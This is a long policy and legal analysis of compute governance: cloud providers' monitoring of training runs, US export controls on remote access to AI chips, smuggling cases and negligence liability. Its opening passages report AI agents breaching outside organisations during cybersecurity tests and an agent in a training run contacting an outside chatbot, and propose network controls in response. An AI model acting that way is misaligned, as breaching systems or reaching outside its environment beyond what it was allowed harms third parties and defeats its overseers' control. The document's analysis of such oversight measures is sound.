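Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the first in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured, but a developer and an outside evaluator can share the work of setting up such a test. Anthropic then halted its external cybersecurity evaluations for a time, which suggests that it saw its arrangements with outsiders as part of the problem. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

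OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI caught the problem itself. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

| Case | Who ran the work | Who was responsible for the environment | Who disclosed it | What the developer accepted |
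|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | OpenAI, as the company running the test | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | That its agents were probably responsible |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic's models, in cybersecurity tests | Whoever configured the tests, possibly with outside evaluators | Anthropic | That its models had breached them |
| Outside chatbot, September | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | That its controls had failed and needed strengthening |

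If a developer runs such a test on rented servers, the cloud provider could do little about it under present arrangements. The provider can measure traffic leaving the servers, but an AI developer's servers routinely send data to the internet for good reasons. If the developer told the provider beforehand that a particular group of machines should have no outside contact, the provider could block their connections or raise an alarm at the first one. This would need no access to the model or the messages, and would cost little compared with pausing training.

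Cloud contracts generally don't require anything like this, since they make customers responsible for their own accounts. The EU code of practice does better on disclosure because its five-day reporting deadline also covers serious cyberattacks involving a covered model. If it applied to the July attack, OpenAI would have had until about 25 July to tell the EU's AI Office. It is less certain that the code covers a model the developer has tested but not yet released.

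### Privacy and the limits of American law

Customers keep their most valuable secrets on rented servers, and the providers have promised not to look at them. Heim and colleagues agree that inspecting customers' code and data would be unacceptable. They would rely on billing and activity records and, once it is developed further, on confidential computing, which could let a customer prove one fact about its work, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing anything else. But confidential computing also makes it harder for a provider to find out anything the customer doesn't want to prove.

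Lu explains that the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the US government but generally not by private companies. However, a company that searches mainly to help the government can become its agent, and the constitutional limits then apply.

Her closest comparison is the law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online companies to report the material they know about but doesn't require them to search for it. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it chose to compare users' files with known images. Other companies have satisfied courts on this point by explaining that such material harms their business. A cloud provider could make the same argument about customers who break its terms. It would have more trouble making that argument if it began searching encrypted training data only after Congress ordered it to.

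Two appeals courts have ruled that investigators overstepped by opening files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others have allowed it. If a provider's software flags a suspicious training run, an employee might therefore need to check it before the government looks further, and the provider would need a business reason for that check.

Lu concludes that the January 2024 proposal would not have turned providers into government agents, because it covered only training runs they already knew about. That may be too generous to the proposal. It used export law's definition of "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable, and it would have required providers to describe the tools they use to detect large training runs. A court might reasonably see that requirement as pressure on providers without such tools to start monitoring.

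She also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would probably be compelled speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Reporting facts such as the number of chips and the length of a run is much safer legally, since customers have a weaker claim to privacy in records that the provider needs for its own business. Legal scholars disagree about some of this. Orin Kerr, for example, has argued that encryption doesn't create a constitutional right to privacy where none existed.

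These limits would matter most if the United States extended monitoring to American customers, as Heim and colleagues recommend. The 2024 proposal covered foreign customers. The Fourth Amendment gives little protection to foreigners outside the country, but they may have rights under their own laws. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share what was necessary.

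### Telling a dangerous job from a harmless one

The evidence that providers can recognise types of work from activity data is promising but limited. Heim and colleagues cite software that was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of AI model a job involved, using a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs. In such studies, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of machine, so accuracy may be lower on a commercial cloud, where customers use all kinds of software.

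Even a 5% error rate could be too high. If a provider checked 10,000 ordinary jobs and wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would have 500 innocent customers to investigate or report. It could avoid this by checking only customers with enough chips to matter. If there were 40 such customers, the same error rate would produce about two false alarms, which the provider could resolve by phone.

This reply works for finding large training runs, but not for telling whether a run is harmful. Training a model to design medicines could use the same number of chips, in the same pattern, as training one to design poisons. Small-scale misuse is even harder to spot, because the criminal's 500 GPUs would look like any other customer's. Identity records and victims' complaints are more useful there than any measurement of chips, and a provider that ignored repeated complaints would be much more open to blame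 than one that failed to notice suspicious electricity use.

Customers could also disguise their work, for example by running the chips unevenly. Heim and colleagues reply that this wastes expensive computing. If the Lisbon company wasted a fifth of its chips' time, it would lose about $67 million, enough to strongly deter a business but perhaps not a government.

### Splitting the work and competing with the customer

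A developer could try to avoid being reported by splitting one training run among several providers, so that none of them sees enough computing use to report. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult. Each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the reporting threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers. Few companies have enough capacity to rent out a share that large.

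The argument is weaker for a developer that only slightly exceeds the line, since two providers would then be enough. Training across distant sites has also become more practical since 2024, as Microsoft's link between Wisconsin and Georgia shows. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how fast a customer can compute as well as the total computing used, because a customer renting an unusually large cluster for a short time may be doing one part of a longer job. They also suggest that providers share information about such customers. This would help, but competitors who exchange details of their customers' plans can break competition law, so it would be better for a regulator to combine the records.

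The most serious difficulty is that many providers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, develop AI models or have a stake in a company that does. A provider that would profit from a partner's new model has little incentive to report that the partner broke the rules. Heim and colleagues describe the incentives to collude on false reports as unusually strong. They propose protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections by regulators and possibly limits on the partnerships themselves. A company such as Google also shouldn't be able to avoid the checks by calling its own training "internal use".

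The opposite problem arises when a provider hosts a rival, as SpaceX does with Anthropic. SpaceX's records of electricity use and chip activity could reveal when Anthropic starts a large training run, and if SpaceX could enforce rules against Anthropic, it could use them to delay a competitor. A contract can forbid SpaceX from exploiting its records or its enforcement power in this way, but Anthropic would find a breach hard to prove. When the host is a rival, a government inspector or an independent auditor would have to do the verifying, and the provider would have to keep accurate records and give them access.

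## Export controls: duties that follow the chip after it is sold

American cloud providers still don't have to identify their foreign customers, but many foreign data centres have effectively had to identify theirs since 19 November 2026. The United States imposes this duty through its chip export controls, which continue to apply to an accelerator after the first sale and bind whoever holds it. A Malaysian company that bought its servers from a Taiwanese one may therefore need US permission before renting them to a new customer.

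### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. A company may need one to export a chip from the United States, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or make a "transfer (in-country)", which means changing the chip's user or use within one foreign country. The controls apply to Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because TSMC uses American technology. A chip remains controlled when a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026).

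The main category covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. TPP is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by how many bits each number uses. An H100's TPP is about 16,000.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran, even if the company operates in Spain. In 2025 BIS moved this requirement to another part of its regulations, as part of a wider rule that it then decided not to enforce. According to Holland & Knight (2026), companies asked whether the requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still applied worldwide.

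### What a seller is supposed to know

Some of these duties apply regardless of what the seller knows. BIS can fine a company that ships H100s to Shenzhen without a licence, even if its staff honestly misread the rules. Other duties apply only when the seller has "knowledge", for example that a buyer in Singapore plans to send the chips on to China.

Under export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided finding them out. A salesperson who suspects a buyer is a front and decides not to ask can therefore legally count as knowing that it is one.

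BIS publishes lists of warning signs, called red flags, that a seller must look into before going ahead with a sale. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes that a rule of December 2024 added eight. Suppose a Singapore trading company, registered last month, orders 100 AI servers. It has no data centre, declines the usual installation service and asks for delivery to a freight company's warehouse. Any one of these facts might have an innocent explanation. If the buyer turns out to have lied, a seller that asked questions, got convincing documents and kept copies has a reasonable defence, while one that asked nothing will struggle to argue that it didn't know.

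The buyer is responsible for illegally reexporting the servers to China. The original seller is also responsible only if it knew, in this broad sense, what would happen. Export law also forbids anyone who later learns that a chip was exported illegally from dealing with it, including by financing, storing, transporting or servicing it. A bank could therefore break the law by continuing to fund a project, and a server maker by carrying out a warranty repair.

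### Why foundries have to ask what a chip is for

In 2024 researchers took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the chip for another Chinese design company, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Since then, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that any advanced logic chip they handle is a restricted data centre chip. They cannot rely on the customer's word alone that the chip is for phones.

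It can overcome the presumption in two main ways, based on either the chip's designer or the number of transistors in the finished package. BIS publishes a list of "approved" designers, and others can be "authorised" if they come from Taiwan or certain allied countries and supply information about themselves. The transistor count matters because a large AI chip needs far more transistors than most other chips (an H100 has 80 billion). The limit was originally 30 billion. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* puts the limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory at 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

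The limit applies to the package because a designer could order several small chips and have them joined later. The foundry might never see the result, but the packaging company would. So the foundry or an approved packaging company has to vouch for the transistor count, and BIS can hold whichever company does so responsible for a false statement.

The November 2026 rule makes this stricter. Foundries can no longer rely on some of the transistor-count routes when the designer or its parent is in China, Malaysia or various other countries. They also need a licence to transfer a restricted chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers can't become authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption. The change also affects small designers with no connection to China. For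 example, a Malaysian start-up may now need BIS's approval before a foundry will make its 20-billion-transistor chip for security cameras.

### The rule that BIS never enforced

The Biden administration tried to control where computing power was built. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and other embargoed countries remained almost entirely shut out. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

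In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. By then the administration had loosened controls on some direct sales to China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. A January 2026 rule replaced the usual presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review, and made approval conditional on screening customers who use them remotely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but that none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

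Chinese companies could meanwhile rent faster chips abroad. The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is meant to stop them doing this on a large scale. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, but BIS may change it after reading public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS issued the rule, though the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, according to BIS (2026).

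### The limit is about 750 H100s

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of the chips they can use. At 16,000 TPP each, 750 H100s reach this threshold. They would fill about 94 eight-chip servers and run on one megawatt of power.

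A cluster of 750 H100s is small for AI training. Running at full speed with 8-bit numbers, it would take about two years to complete 10^26 operations, Biden's reporting threshold, and much longer in practice. But it could train smaller models, adapt existing ones or serve a great many users.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, which allowed more than twice as much without a licence. Faegre Drinker (2025) puts that allowance at 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,680 H100s. The comparison is a little misleading because the older rule limited how many chips a company could buy, while the new one limits how many it can make available to Chinese companies. Under this part of the new rule, a data centre with 100,000 chips and no Chinese users needs no licence.

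TPP also measures only speed, not how long the chips are used. On its face, the rule would cover a data centre that lets a Chinese company use 800 H100s for one week but not one that lets it use 700 for five years, although the second arrangement would allow more than 200 times as much computing.

A data centre company can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two of its sites if the sites are "linked". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. They can be linked by a digital connection alone. The rule seems weaker against a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated companies, for a total of 14,000 chips. If the customer's own software spread work between the sites, they might count as linked,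 but none of the 20 companies would necessarily know about the others.

The rule also covers indirect access. If a Chinese company paid a Thai company to rent the chips and train a model for it, those chips would count towards the limit. According to Holland & Knight, BIS goes further in its explanation of the rule and includes customers that supply models of "super intelligence" (the administration's term for AI) to Chinese companies. Read literally, this could include a European developer that sells a Chinese bank ordinary access to its chatbot.

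The rule does not appear to cover chips inside the United States, because renting them out involves no export. A Chinese company could still try to rent them from an American data centre.

### What suppliers and operators have to do

Before a sale, the supplier must find out how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese persons own or control any of them directly or indirectly, and keep records of what it learns. It must also tell the buyer that a later change to a restricted use would need BIS's permission.

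Law firms disagree slightly about what happens if the data centre won't answer. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) and WilmerHale read the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a restricted use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the refusal as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before proceeding. If A&O Shearman is right, the supplier could perhaps rely on other evidence, such as public records of who owns the customers. Under either reading, shipping the chips without an answer would be reckless.

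The presumption helps BIS in an enforcement case. Normally BIS would have to show that a supplier suspected something, but under the presumption it could point to an unanswered question about customers. Suppliers may struggle to get answers because data centres often promise to keep their customers' names confidential.

After the sale, most of the duty passes to the operator. If the operator starts giving Chinese companies more computing power than the limit allows, BIS counts the change as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. The operator is responsible even if it bought the servers second-hand and had no part in importing them. BIS will decide licence applications case by case but has not explained what it will consider.

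Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with "significant" computing before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the same 12 million. Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that has applied but has no licence when the 90 days run out. If BIS takes four months to decide, a careful operator might have to cut off its customer while it waits.

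A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. This duty doesn't depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's customers, which makes it much simpler to enforce. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports on the companies involved and the type and number of chips. BIS presumes that it will approve applications to send chips to the United Arab Emirates, and some listed companies need no licence.

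### One data centre in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre in Johor with 2,000 H100s, which it bought from a Taiwanese server maker in 2025. It has four groups of chips:

| Who uses the chips | H100s | TPP | Does it count towards the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailer in Singapore with a parent in Hangzhou | 600 | 9.6 million | Yes |
| Start-up in Kuala Lumpur, adapting a model for a phone maker in Shenzhen | 200 | 3.2 million | Yes, as indirect access |
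| Malaysian bank | 700 | 11.2 million | No |
| Nobody yet | 500 | 8 million | No |

The operator knows that the retailer is Chinese-owned and thinks the total is below the limit. But the start-up's work for Shenzhen brings the total to 12.8 million TPP, so the operator should apply for a licence by 17 February. It could also take back 50 chips from the start-up. That would leave Chinese companies with 750 chips and 12 million TPP, and the licence duty applies only above 12 million.

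The operator may not find this out until it tries to buy more chips and its supplier asks who owns its customers and what those customers do for Chinese companies. An ownership check would not be enough, because the start-up has no Chinese shareholders. The operator would have to ask about the start-up's own clients, and the start-up might refuse to name them. If the operator tells its supplier about the refusal, the sale will probably stop.

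Even if the start-up answers and the operator takes back the 50 chips, the supplier still needs a licence to send new chips to Malaysia because the operator is Malaysian-owned. If an American cloud company owned the hall, the supplier would not need a licence, subject to monthly reports, but the 12 million limit would still apply because it has no exception for American operators.

In March the retailer asks for 300 of the unused chips. Chinese companies would then have a total of 1,050 chips, or 16.8 million TPP. The chips are already in the building, and the server maker has no part in the deal, so the operator has to apply for the licence itself. Moving the start-up to a second site in Penang wouldn't help if the operator ran both sites as one system.

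The retailer then tells the operator that it uses the chips only to recommend products. The rule exempts computing used solely for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, as long as the company relying on the exemption files a report with BIS. The system must not generate text, images, audio, video or software, so the retailer would lose the exemption if it also used the chips to write product descriptions. The operator would have to rely on the retailer's account of how it uses the chips. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover the retailer while the start-up was using chips in the same hall for something else.

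BIS now interprets its 2023 controls as already requiring a licence when a Chinese company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, which it defines as using more than half of the total computing. In Johor, Chinese use was 40% at the start and would reach 52.5% after the retailer's expansion. BIS sets out this test separately from the newer one, so a data centre with only 400 H100s could need a licence if it rented 250 of them to a Chinese customer.

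### Is renting out computing an export?

BIS used to take the opposite view of cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia received only the results of its calculations, so nobody needed a licence.

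BIS can argue that the new rule is consistent with this opinion because the rule regulates physical chips. The licence covers a chip's export, reexport or transfer, and remote access matters only in deciding whether the chip is going to a forbidden use. Export law has long restricted ordinary goods because of their intended use, such as a pump meant for a nuclear weapons plant. BIS's regulations already defined a transfer within a country as a change in an item's "end use or end user". On that definition, giving a Chinese company access to chips that a Malaysian bank used to rent looks like a transfer, even if the chips don't move.

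The argument is strong for new shipments, because BIS can clearly refuse to let a chip go to a data centre based on what the data centre will do with it. The argument is weaker for the Johor operator's deal with the retailer. The operator owns the same chips before and after the deal, still rents them out, and needs permission only because of who the tenant is. In practice BIS would be licensing a service, which its earlier opinion treated as outside the regulations.

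Congress has considered giving BIS this power explicitly. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed but the Senate has not, would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). WilmerHale points out that BIS supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. A company challenging the rule would certainly cite that support. It isn't conclusive, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, but it makes BIS's present confidence harder to defend.

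The 90-day requirement has the weakest legal basis. A data centre that has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 has not changed the use of its chips, so there is no obvious transfer to license. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. But BIS clearly has the power to refuse the operator more chips, and that threat may be enough to make it comply.

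BIS's claim that the 2023 controls always covered a Chinese company's majority use of a data centre may cause the most immediate trouble. BIS advises companies that broke the controls to report themselves, but Morrison Foerster calls its claims about past deployments "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to think they were acting lawfully. In May 2025 BIS had warned cloud companies about customers training models for weapons or military intelligence, which suggested a narrower concern. An operator that reports itself now may be admitting to something a court would later find legal, while one that stays silent risks a heavier penalty if BIS is right.

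A court may not settle this soon. Since 2024, American judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law, which would help a challenger. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency. Few data centre companies want to sue BIS anyway, because it decides whether they can buy Nvidia's next chip.

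### Smuggling cases and Megaspeed

A company that breaks export law can face a civil fine of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. People who break it wilfully can face criminal charges and up to 20 years in prison. If the Johor operator rented out its spare chips without a licence, BIS would have to decide whether the "value of the transaction" meant the price of the chips or the rent.

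Fines can be large because the limit is twice the value of the transaction. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American company that makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay $252 million over unlicensed shipments to the Chinese foundry SMIC. It had sent the equipment, worth about $126 million, through its South Korean subsidiary.

Criminal cases over AI chips have mostly involved intermediaries accused of lying about where the chips were going. A Texas businessman pleaded guilty in 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that he and others exported or tried to export. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company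 in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the three used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Supermicro was not charged and said the alleged conduct broke its policies.

Wilful conduct is easier to prove when there are false invoices or fake servers than when a supplier merely failed to ask enough questions. Under the November rule, BIS can now also count a missing customer record against such a supplier.

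Prosecutors outside the United States generally enforce their own countries' laws, which may not forbid the same things as US law. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers they were buying, which may have contained Nvidia chips.

The most prominent open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer. It faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed has said it complies with American export controls. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiries, including visits to Megaspeed's sites, had given it no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips.

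Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling, according to a New York Times report summarised by Lau and colleagues. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Members of Congress have criticised the commerce secretary for not acting sooner. A spokesman for the department said it had followed proper procedure. The timing alone doesn't show that the lawyers' contact caused the handover.

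On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending them controlled goods without a licence. BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens American security or foreign policy interests, so the listing doesn't establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The listing doesn't remove any chips already in Megaspeed's data centres, but the company may find it difficult to repair or replace them because suppliers will now need licences for many of the parts.

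### What Malaysia requires

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit and give the government at least 30 days' notice before exporting American high-performance AI chips from Malaysia or moving them through the country. The government acted under pressure from Washington, but the notices also give it a record of a trade it had known little about.

Malaysia's July 2025 duty covers chips that leave the country or pass through it. The American rule concerns who uses the chips that stay there, which the Malaysian duty doesn't help establish. The Johor operator could comply fully with Malaysia's permit system and still exceed BIS's limit.

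The operator has to reveal its customers' ownership to a foreign supplier, which may have to show the records to a foreign government. A customer might reasonably object, especially if the supplier also sells to its competitors. Reporting large customers to the Malaysian authorities would be easier to justify, and the authorities could check company registers that a supplier in Taiwan can't. But this would help the operator buy chips only if BIS accepted Malaysia's checks. The new rule gives BIS some scope to do so, because BIS will consider how effective a country's export controls are, and how well it cooperates on enforcement, when it reviews licences for the five added countries.

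### What is in the defence bill

Congress may soon put some of these controls into law. The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, has passed every year for more than half a century, so members often attach other measures to it. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act included in the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The version the House had passed contained nothing comparable.

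By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act in the final bill, according to unnamed people quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Chip Security Act would require location or inventory checks on exported chips. The final text was not yet public and neither chamber had voted on it, so none of the three acts was law.

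The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies selling chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. The administration might still be able to license sales of the H200, which is one generation older, case by case. Lau and colleagues had described a version in circulation a few days earlier that would make the ban on the most advanced chips permanent. The bill as introduced in the House instead gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences.

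The MATCH Act would require American officials to negotiate with allies over restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China, and then direct the administration to impose controls that reach foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the revised version would require them to get American permission. That is a significant concession, because machines that print circuits need regular maintenance to keep working. An ASML engineer in Shanghai could therefore be in much the same position as the Johor operator, needing a licence from Washington to work on a machine sold years earlier.

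The AI Overwatch Act also contains provisions to prevent Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. If the final text keeps them, BIS could much more easily rebut the argument that it lacks authority over rented computing. The provisions would be less helpful to BIS's claims about deals made since 2023 but before Congress acted, while its published advice still treated renting out computing as outside its rules.

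## What courts can make suppliers pay for

A company that breaks American export law pays its fine to the government. Someone harmed by a diverted chip, a failed data centre or an attack from rented servers has to sue for compensation, and often has no contract with the company they are suing. The usual claim is negligence, which does not require one.

To win, the victim has to prove that the supplier owed them a duty to take care, that it broke that duty by being less careful than a reasonable company, that this caused the harm, and that the harm is a kind that courts compensate. The details differ between countries and between American states.

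### An outage that costs only money

Suppose the data centre in the hospital example also hosts a card payment service. When the untested standby pump fails, a restaurant that relies on the service can't take payments and loses $6,000. Its contract is with the payment company, which has capped its liability, so the restaurant sues the data centre operator instead.

The claim would probably fail at the first step, which is to show that the operator owed the claimant a duty. American and British courts generally hold that a company has no duty to protect strangers from purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's own property. Breach is easy to prove, because a reasonable operator tests its pumps. Cause is fairly easy too, though the operator would argue that the payment company should have had a second site.

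In the 1973 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a contractor's digger cut the power cable to a steelworks, and the metal in the furnace spoiled. The Court of Appeal awarded £368 for the metal and £400 for the lost profit on it, but refused £1,767 for the profit on four more batches that the works could have melted if the power had stayed on. By the same reasoning, if the outage that cost the restaurant its payments had also shut down its freezer and spoiled $800 of fish, the restaurant would have a better claim for the fish than for the payments.

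Courts distinguish physical damage from purely financial loss, even though the owner loses money either way, because physical damage is usually limited in extent while financial loss can spread to almost anyone. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Without the rule, 100,000 businesses that each lost $6,000 in one cloud outage could claim $600 million for a single mistake, which would bankrupt most operators. But under the rule, a careless operator pays for only a small part of the losses it causes others.

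Some courts allow claims for purely economic loss. In 1985 New Jersey's highest court let the airline People Express sue over a railway accident that had forced it to evacuate its terminal, because the railway could have foreseen harm to that airline in particular. French courts do not exclude purely economic loss as a category. A supplier's customer may also have a better chance than someone who has no contract with the supplier. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. A Georgia judge let Delta's claim for gross negligence go ahead in 2025, but Delta had a contract with CrowdStrike and its own computers had crashed.

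The stroke patient suffered a physical injury, so the economic loss rule wouldn't block a claim. The patient would still have to persuade a court that a data centre operator owes a duty to people treated by its tenant's customers, and that an earlier scan would have prevented the damage.

### An attack from rented servers

The bank whose attacker rented 500 GPUs faces a different problem with duty. Courts seldom require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime, unless the company had a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or helped to create the danger.

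The Texas Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of liability for other people's carelessness in *In re Home Depot* (2026). Home Depot had hired a trucking company whose driver ran a red light, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Texas Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Passive Shippers*. The court held that Home Depot owed the victims no duty, and its opinion, published by FindLaw, rejected the claim as "untethered from control, conduct, and risk". A cloud provider would argue that renting out servers is just as ordinary as shipping goods, but it has more control than a shipper because it can switch the servers off.

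The bank would also struggle to prove breach, since American law does not yet require providers to identify their customers. The provider would argue that it did not cause the loss, because the criminal could have rented the same chips elsewhere. Both arguments would be much weaker if the bank's security staff reported the attack on Monday and the provider did nothing until Friday. The bank could then at least try to recover what it lost after Monday.

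| Step | Restaurant against data centre operator | Bank against cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Probably fails, because the loss is purely economic | Probably fails, because a stranger committed the crime |
| Breach | Strong: nobody had tested the pump for a year | Weak, unless the provider ignored a warning |
| Cause | Fairly strong | Weak, but stronger for losses after a warning |
| Loss | Easy to count but the wrong kind | Mostly money too, perhaps with some destroyed data |

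The bank would have a better case if an AI developer's own agents had attacked it, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The developer could not blame a third party, because it had started the agents and chosen the environment they ran in. It might still argue that the bank's loss was purely economic.

### Helping someone else do wrong

The bank could also argue for secondary liability, meaning that the provider shares responsibility for the criminal's wrong because it helped him. Two recent US Supreme Court decisions have made such claims much harder to win against companies that serve the general public.

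The first case followed an attack for the terrorist group ISIS that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that covers anyone who aids terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had not done enough to remove the group.

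In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided and abetted an ISIS attack. Liability requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, according to the opinion (quoted in Jones Day, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act*, 2023). The companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had no particular connection to the attack. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant who helped a great deal can be liable on weaker proof of knowledge, and vice versa, though failing to act is rarely enough (Paul, Weiss, 2023).

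The Court contrasted the platforms with the defendant in *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case in which a burglar killed a homeowner. The defendant was the burglar's partner, who had kept the accounts for his stolen goods for years and lived on the proceeds. She was liable for the killing, although she was not there and had not known of any plan to kill. A cloud provider that sends the same monthly invoice to 50,000 customers is in a very different position from hers.

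In the second case, *Cox v. Sony*, the supplier had much more specific knowledge. Cox, an American internet provider, had received more than 160,000 notices that particular subscribers were copying music illegally, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. It sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but over about two years it permanently disconnected only 32 subscribers for copyright infringement, while disconnecting more than 600,000 for not paying their bills.

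In 2019, a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the copying, as Stohr reported in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. The Supreme Court reversed that finding in March 2026. It held that a company isn't liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some will use it to infringe, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026). The copyright owner must show that the company encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement.

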